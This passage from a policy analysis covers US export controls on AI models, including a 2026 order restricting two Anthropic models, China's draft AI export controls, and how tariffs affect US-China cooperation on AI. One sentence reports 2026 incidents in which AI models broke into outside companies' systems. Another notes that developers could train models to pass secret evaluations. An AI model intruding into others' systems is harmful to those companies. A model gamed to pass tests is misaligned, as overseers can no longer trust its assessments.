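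Distillation is probably a more serious problem than this comparison suggests, given the scale on which Chinese companies have allegedly done it. But a company that distils a model trains its own model to imitate the answers and doesn't obtain the original's weights. The argument also supports a much narrower order than the one Anthropic received, because distillation takes a very large number of queries. The government could require a licence for bulk use, or for customers who won't prove who owns them, without cutting off a lawyer in Toronto who asks ten questions a day.

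### Other legal theories

Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Rozenshtein doubted that remote use of a model is an export, but thought the government could treat particular answers, such as code for a cyberattack, as exports. This theory avoids the dispute over release, because an answer plainly reaches the user. It would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

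The published letter didn't rely on this theory. It named the two models but none of their outputs, and didn't identify the controlled items those outputs could help someone build. Harvard Law Review concludes that the order's legal backing was novel and uncertain.

The Treasury Department could try to restrict access to models through sanctions, as its Russia sanctions already do for some cloud services, but the law behind them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead place certain models in a temporary category for items that don't yet have their own classification, and publish the technical limits. All developers would then know which models were covered, but BIS would still have to explain why giving access to a model counts as an export.

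### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the Commerce Department's statutory authority. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies, so a company generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

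The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that officials might send another letter at any time. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

Congress could answer the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026. The Senate doesn't appear to have done so, and on 18 November WilmerHale still described the Act as proposed. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

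Critics of the June order see the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't already have this power. They have a point, especially since BIS itself lobbied for the bill. But legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, so a court might not give the critics' argument much weight.

### Licensing in practice

The government can influence developers even when its legal authority is doubtful, if none of them wants to keep its best model offline for months while challenging that authority in court. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the White House had asked it to limit the model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The government approved a wider launch on 8 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government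 picking the customers".

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made the argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). The executive order had said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing, yet ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic. Two weeks after that, OpenAI accepted limits that no published rule required. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models.

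Conner objects that a president could secretly use the power behind the order against Anthropic to reward friends or punish critics, but doesn't claim that the order itself was necessarily wrong and accepts that another administration might have done the same. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic and the administration therefore both accept that the government should sometimes stop a release, but they disagree about whether the June order was justified and what process should come first.

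The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but has kept it secret. Companies outside the process can't tell which models it covers, or whether it affects their freedom to share models with other governments. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts this with older export rules, which published limits such as the length of encryption keys and kept only the government's methods of assessment secret. Officials have good reason to hide the tests, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but much less reason to hide the threshold for testing, which could be as simple as an amount of computing power.

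The order also alarmed governments whose economies rely on American models. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could switch models off overnight, both those economies and the American companies would be harmed. This is a problem for people who want to sell American AI widely to gain leverage, because customers who have seen Washington use that leverage have a reason to look for a supplier it can't cut off. They can already download Chinese models and run them on their own machines.

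### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The proposal would ban some exports outright. According to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, these include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for national defence or critical infrastructure.

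According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), other large models would need a licence if their training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if they had at least two trillion weights, or if they ranked among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. The controls would apply to the weights and to unpublished technology such as source code and training methods.

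The computing threshold is the same as the Diffusion Rule's, but no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The size test covers more models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking test could cover almost any successful model, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

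Like American law, the draft exempts technology that is already public. It also doesn't cover foreign customers who use a Chinese model through an app, website or online service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Installing a covered model on computers abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that used its own foreign data centre could qualify for an automatic licence. A customer in Paris could therefore use a model hosted in Hangzhou without a licence, but the developer might need one to install the same model on an American company's servers in Frankfurt.

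The table compares the draft with the two American measures.

| | Diffusion Rule's control on weights | June 2026 letter to Anthropic | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Closed weights | Two named models, including access to them | Weights, source code and other core technology |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | None | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion weights or a top-ten ranking |
| Weights already public | Exempt | Neither model had public weights | Exempt |
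| Use over a network | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Status | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | In force from 12 to 30 June 2026 | Proposed, with temporary registration since 16 October |

It is less clear how China would treat the first release of a new model's weights. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let a company go ahead with an export once it has registered it. ChinaTalk notes that the temporary registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to include publishing. If so, Beijing would learn of each major release in advance and could more easily start refusing permission later. Developers also have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

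The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and gave the example of technology that writes malicious code on its own. The draft would also help China keep valuable technology at home. Companies must now register a transfer of control over listed technology to a foreign owner, and would later need a licence for it. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, the start-up that moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it. Chinese authorities eventually used a security review to have the deal reversed. Under the new rules, they could stop a similar deal through export law, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

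### Open weights and foreign developers

Export controls can do very little about weights that are already public, because nobody can recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious opportunities come before publication, when a developer still needs chips and nobody else has the weights. The US government could try to stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, though it would have to overcome the free-speech objection.

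The US government has no similar power over a Chinese company that trains and publishes a model in China. BIS has removed the rule under which it claimed authority over foreign weights trained on American chips, and that rule exempted published weights anyway. If a Chinese developer trained a model on smuggled chips, American officials could punish the smugglers and companies within their reach, but the model would still be available unless Beijing stopped its release.

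Export law therefore works mainly on a country's own closed models, before release or while the developer still hosts them. The US government could cut off Fable 5 users worldwide because one American company controlled the computers it ran on. A letter from the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese developer Z.ai published in the same month. US government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

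## What tariffs do to cooperation on AI

Only the Chinese government can stop a developer in China from publishing a model, so limits on Chinese models depend on what it will agree to. Since 2025 the American and Chinese governments have been negotiating over tariffs, minerals, chips and AI, often at the same meetings. People who follow the talks disagree about how tariffs affect the chances of an agreement on AI.

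Some think tariffs worsen relations, making it harder for officials to share test results with the other side or admit its inspectors. Others think tariffs give a government leverage, because it can offer to lower them in return for concessions. A third view is that trade and AI safety are separate issues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to this view in November 2026 when he said that an understanding with China on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

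### Trading one issue for another

Suppose that inspections of data centres would benefit the United States by 5 units and harm China by 3, while a tariff cut would benefit China by 4 and harm the United States by 2. If each measure were proposed on its own, China would refuse the inspections and the United States would refuse the tariff cut. If they agreed to both, the United States would gain 3 and China would gain 1. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett made this argument for linking issues in 1979.

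The deal fails if China sees more than a one-in-four chance that Washington will restore the tariff once the inspections are over, because the tariff cut is then worth less than 3 to China on average.

Some evidence suggests that linking issues in negotiations works. In a 2012 study, Paul Poast compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945 and found that offers of trade concessions made agreement substantially more likely. Christina Davis's 2004 study of American farm-trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union found that governments opened their markets more when the talks also covered other sectors. But both studies mostly concern bargaining between friendly or potentially friendly governments.

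Threats seem to work less well on rivals. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments are keenest to use economic pressure on adversaries, who concede less because they fear that conceding would weaken them in the next dispute. In William Nordhaus's 2015 model of a "climate club", a small tariff on non-members leads most of them to join, but they can escape the tariff by cutting their emissions. The United States has justified its tariffs on China by citing fentanyl, trade imbalances and excess factory capacity, so a change in Chinese AI policy wouldn't remove the stated reasons for them.

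Research on whether trade keeps the peace is divided. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that pairs of countries that depended more on trade with each other had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. Katherine Barbieri had found the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Dale Copeland explains the disagreement by arguing that expectations of future trade matter more than its current level, which would make a temporary tariff less harmful than a lasting cut-off. All of this research concerns armed conflict, so the findings may not carry over to technical cooperation.

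During the Cold War, arms control survived a trade dispute. In January 1975 the Soviet Union rejected a trade agreement with the United States because Congress had made normal tariffs conditional on freer emigration. Congress wanted more Jews to be allowed to leave, but Jewish emigration fell that year. Arms talks continued, and the two countries signed the SALT II treaty in 1979.

China has been more willing to link separate issues, at least over Taiwan. It suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after the Speaker of the House visited Taipei, and suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island.

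### Tariffs and rare earths in 2025

President Trump placed new tariffs on Chinese goods in February and March 2025 and raised them in April. China retaliated, and within days the added tariffs had reached 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American goods. The two governments cut them to 30% and 10% in May.

Minerals gave China more leverage than its own tariffs did. China mines or refines much of the world's supply of several materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, including 99% of primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls. In April 2025 it imposed export controls on seven rare earth elements, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, according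 to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The United States soon began lifting export controls in exchange for minerals. In May it restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and in July it lifted the restriction under a deal that also restarted China's rare earth shipments.

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which covered some goods made abroad. A German company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The usual American threshold for controlled content is 25%. China also claimed authority over magnets and other listed materials that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would have individually reviewed any sale for use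 in the most advanced chips or in AI research with potential military uses.

China would have struggled to fine a magnet maker in Germany, but it could have refused to send the company more rare earths. The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and new controls on critical software.

### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi Jinping settled the dispute for a year when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to suspend the October controls, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy more soybeans. The United States cut its fentanyl tariff by ten percentage points, leaving 20% in duties added that year. It also suspended a rule that extended the Entity List, its register of restricted buyers, to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

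That last concession is the clearest evidence that trade pressure can change technology controls. The suspended rule would have made it harder for a listed Chinese company to buy restricted goods through a subsidiary, a loophole that supporters of chip controls have complained about for years. But China gained the concession through mineral controls, and its pressure loosened American controls without producing any cooperation on AI.

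The White House overstated the deal when it described it as the "de facto removal" of mineral controls that China had imposed since 2023. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on exports to American military users remain.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

Trump imposed most of these tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs.

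The administration replaced them in stages, as News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) describes. It first used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, under which tariffs expire after 150 days, and then Section 301, which deals with unfair trade practices. An investigation into forced labour led to tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 countries. On 25 November the administration proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, including 20% on China, for subsidising more factory capacity than the market would support.

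The ruling has made tariffs slower to impose. Under emergency powers, Trump could raise a rate overnight, but a Section 301 tariff requires an investigation and usually public comments and a hearing. That delay weakens tariff threats made during a negotiation. It could also make an American promise to keep tariffs low slightly more believable, which matters if the US wants Beijing to give up something lasting in return.

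### Tariff cuts and an AI channel

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that they also seem to have agreed on how Washington would restore the tariffs the Supreme Court had struck down.

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. The leaders extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and each country agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, such as American corn and Chinese toasters. The American goods covered make up about 30% of US exports to China, according to Reuters' *China and US have agreed to tariff cuts on $60 billion*. China also promised to import ten million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028.

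The United States and China also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

These AI arrangements came out of the trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. The ministry later listed the dialogue among ten outcomes of the trade talks, as Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026) reports.

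Still, neither government seems to have traded a tariff cut for the AI channel. They exchanged tariff cuts of equal size, and both benefit from a way to warn each other about accidents while giving up little. The United States also refused to negotiate over its chip controls, according to an opinion article in Cyprus Mail (2026).

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries' leaders and threatened countermeasures.

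Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. They announced no start date for the September tariff cuts, but the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump used the phrase "joint guardrails" in remarks the next day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would require or when the two sides would negotiate them. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the understanding on military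 AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### The two weeks after Shenzhen

On 24 November, three days before its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to end, China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. It could easily have retaliated for the chip rule by letting the suspension expire. The first meeting of a joint working group on farm trade also went ahead in Beijing that week.

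Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what to do, and that China could still act later, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

The proposed 20% tariff followed on 25 November. The rate is close to what China had accepted at Busan. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) notes that certain goods covered by the Board of Trade deal would be exempt. But Washington said it could double the rate to 40% if China didn't address its concerns. HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026) reports that many observers see the proposal as an attempt to gain bargaining power before Trump and Xi meet again in Miami in mid-December. HK01 doubts this will work on a government that has already endured tariffs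 above 100%.

Relations then worsened. On 30 November China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts, and hours later three American departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. China cited national security for the robot controls and applied them to every country, so it is unclear whether they were a response to the chip rule.

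The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, two days after the tariff announcement, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 5 December neither government appeared to have published an account of it, so it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

### Which view the sequence favours

The events of 2026 best fit a loose version of the separate-tracks view. The AI talks are part of the trade talks, but the two governments have kept making small promises about AI while raising the economic pressure on each other. If tariffs and chip controls quickly destroyed AI cooperation, the damage would probably have shown at the Shenzhen meeting, but China promised more cooperation there.

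There is less evidence for the view that tariffs can be used as leverage to win cooperation on AI. China used its mineral controls to win changes to American export controls, and the United States used tariffs to win purchases of soybeans and coal. But neither government is known to have made a commitment on AI in exchange for a tariff cut.

Whether tariffs damage relations is harder to judge. The two governments held no known official talks on AI risk during the tariff war of 2025 and resumed them after the truce, as one would expect if tariffs damaged relations. But they had held only one session before the tariffs, in Geneva in May 2024, and had never arranged a second, so the talks may have stalled for other reasons.

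The order of events alone can't show what caused them. The AI incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke into outside companies' systems, gave both governments a reason to want a warning channel whatever happened to tariffs. Xi also wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027, as The Straits Times notes, which could explain both the tariff cuts and the AI dialogue even if neither led to the other. Governments also act on what they expect, so if China knew in September that new chip controls were likely, its restraint in November may not show much about how it responds to surprises.

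The AI promises the two countries have made so far also require little of them. A government might keep an incident hotline open throughout a trade war and still refuse to let the other side's inspectors into its data centres. The international proposals that would limit training need far more trust than anything the two countries have tried.

The end of the truce on 10 January could be a better test. If the truce lapses and tariffs rise but the AI dialogue continues, the separate-tracks view will look stronger. If China cancels the dialogue, analysts will still have to work out whether it was reacting to the tariffs or to the chip rule.

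### A tariff on chips bound for China

In January 2026 the Trump administration used a tariff to take a share of Nvidia's sales to China. When Trump approved H200 sales the previous month, he said the US government would receive 25% of the proceeds. On 14 January he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232, which allows tariffs to protect national security.

The tariff covers two narrow ranges of chips, according to Mondaq (2026). The first, which includes the H200, covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second includes AMD's MI325X. Importers don't pay if the chips are for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs or several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported.

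Nvidia would normally ship those chips straight from Taiwan to China, but BIS requires them to be tested in the United States, so they incur the tariff when they enter. Under American customs law, a company can often get back most of the duty on imports it re-exports, so the arrangement works only if Nvidia can't claim that refund.

At a price of $27,000, roughly what Nvidia reportedly offered Chinese buyers, the sum depends on whether the price already includes the tariff:

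| | Value before tariff | Tariff at 25% | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff added to the $27,000 | $27,000 | $6,750 | $33,750 |
| Tariff included in the $27,000 | $21,600 | $5,400 | $27,000 |

A million H200s would therefore bring in between $5.4 billion and $6.75 billion. Actual sales have been much smaller. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October would have produced at most about $600 million. The government would also collect less if Nvidia could declare a customs value below the price its Chinese customers pay.

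The tariff probably doesn't deter many buyers. It would raise Nvidia's asking price from roughly 180,000 yuan to 225,000 yuan, which is still less than Huawei charges for its weaker 950DT.

### The ban on export taxes

The detour through the United States matters because the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". Southern states that depended on crop exports insisted on the ban in 1787. A plain 25% charge on exports to China would almost certainly violate the ban. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because shippers paid a percentage of their cargo's value, which made it a tax rather than a fee for using the port.

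The government can argue that it is taxing imports, which the Constitution allows, and that a Taiwanese chip passing briefly through a laboratory isn't an American export under the Constitution's ban on export taxes. A challenger could reply that the same chip escapes the tariff if it stays in an American data centre, so the government is really taxing the plan to export it. The Supreme Court said in *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886) that the ban covers duties imposed because goods are intended for export. The challenger seems to have the better argument, though no court appears to have ruled on the question.

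Nvidia is the most obvious plaintiff, but it has good reason not to sue. It needs licences from the department whose scheme it would be challenging, and it would rather sell H200s with a 25% tariff than not sell them at all. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application, which may be another reason the administration chose a tariff.

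The charge makes it harder to claim that chip controls serve security alone. A payment of $6,750 doesn't make an H200 in Shanghai any less dangerous to the United States, and if the chip isn't a serious danger, there is no security reason to require a licence. Defenders can say that the testing has its own security purpose, and that the H200 is risky enough to restrict but safe enough to sell in limited numbers. That is a reasonable position, but it explains the cap on shipments better than it explains the tariff. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approving more licences.

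A charge on each sale may lead other governments to doubt that the controls are meant for security. Chinese officials have long said the controls are meant to hold back China's economy, and the charge makes this easier to argue. Washington is also asking the Dutch to give up sales of ASML's machines for the sake of common security while it takes a share of the revenue from Nvidia's sales.

### Tariffs on the countries that make chips and tools

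Chip controls depend on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the United States has put tariffs on all of them. In 2025 and early 2026 the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan made deals that capped the rate for most of their goods at 15%. Japan also promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. The Supreme Court's ruling removed the emergency tariffs behind those deals, and the administration now wants to restore similar rates. The table, based on National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), shows the main proposed rates and the higher rates that Washington may impose if it finds talks or existing commitments unsatisfactory.

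| Economy | Proposed rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 15% | 20% |
| Japan | 15% | 20% |
| South Korea | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 15% | 25% |
| China | 20% | 40% |

For many goods these rates would include tariffs that importers already pay, so the real increase could be modest, according to Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026). The administration hasn't set a date for the rates to take effect.

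Some of the deals include promises about technology, and two from 2025 are the best examples of governments using tariffs to get agreement on chip controls. In a joint statement that August, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Malaysia went further in its October agreement, promising to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them.

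The promises may not have changed much. The EU's promise didn't stop five of its members from backing the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act in November 2026. Malaysia told its data centres that month to obey the American chip rule, but it had a strong reason to do so anyway, since Washington can cut off their supply of chips. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the rule, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. Their dependence on American chip-making tools explains this better than a tariff on Korean cars does.

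Tariffs don't seem to have broken the existing cooperation either. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands, with tariffs over Greenland, and withdrew the threat within days. The Dutch kept their licence requirements for ASML's machines throughout.

A bigger problem for allies may be that the United States can trade away a policy after they have acted on it. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. It cited concerns about how the company was run, but court documents showed that American officials had pressed for the removal of Nexperia's Chinese chief executive as a condition of avoiding the new rule on subsidiaries. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. A month later, at Busan, the United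 States suspended the rule, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. This gives allied governments a reason to hesitate before joining another American restriction.

### Pressure on European digital rules

The Trump administration has also used tariffs against the EU's rules for American technology companies. In August 2025, Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports for countries with digital taxes or digital-market rules. That November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that they could get lower steel and aluminium tariffs if they reconsidered their digital rules.

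This kind of pressure has worked at least once. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services. Two days later Canada dropped the tax, and the talks resumed. The demand was specific, and Canada sends most of its exports to the United States.

The European case is less clear. On 19 November 2025, a few days before Lutnick made his offer, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's strictest rules, and the delay became law in July 2026. American pressure had been building for months before the proposal, but European companies had also asked for a delay, the technical standards weren't ready, and Mario Draghi had called for a pause. The delay would probably have happened without the tariffs, though they may have made it easier to pass.

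The EU didn't postpone the AI Act's duties for developers of advanced models, and those duties affect American companies more directly. US hearings on the new tariffs begin on 25 January, so European officials may have to decide how hard to press OpenAI and Anthropic in the planned proceedings while the US government is choosing between a 15% and a 20% tariff.

### Joint work on AI safety

The clearest case of a trade dispute interrupting AI cooperation is between the United States and Britain. In September 2025 the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, which included joint work by their AI testing bodies, the American CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. In December the United States suspended talks on carrying out the deal because it was unhappy with Britain's progress on trade matters unrelated to model testing, such as food standards and Britain's tax on digital services.

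The tariff disputes seem to have done limited damage to technical work. Officials in both countries assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026 and reached similar conclusions about its hacking abilities. Other countries' AI safety institutes also kept working together during the disputes. Members of an international network that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea tested AI agents together in 2025.

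American enthusiasm for international cooperation on AI had faded before the main tariffs of April 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI, and the United States declined to sign the joint declaration. It would therefore be easy to mistakenly blame the tariffs for the weaker cooperation that followed them.
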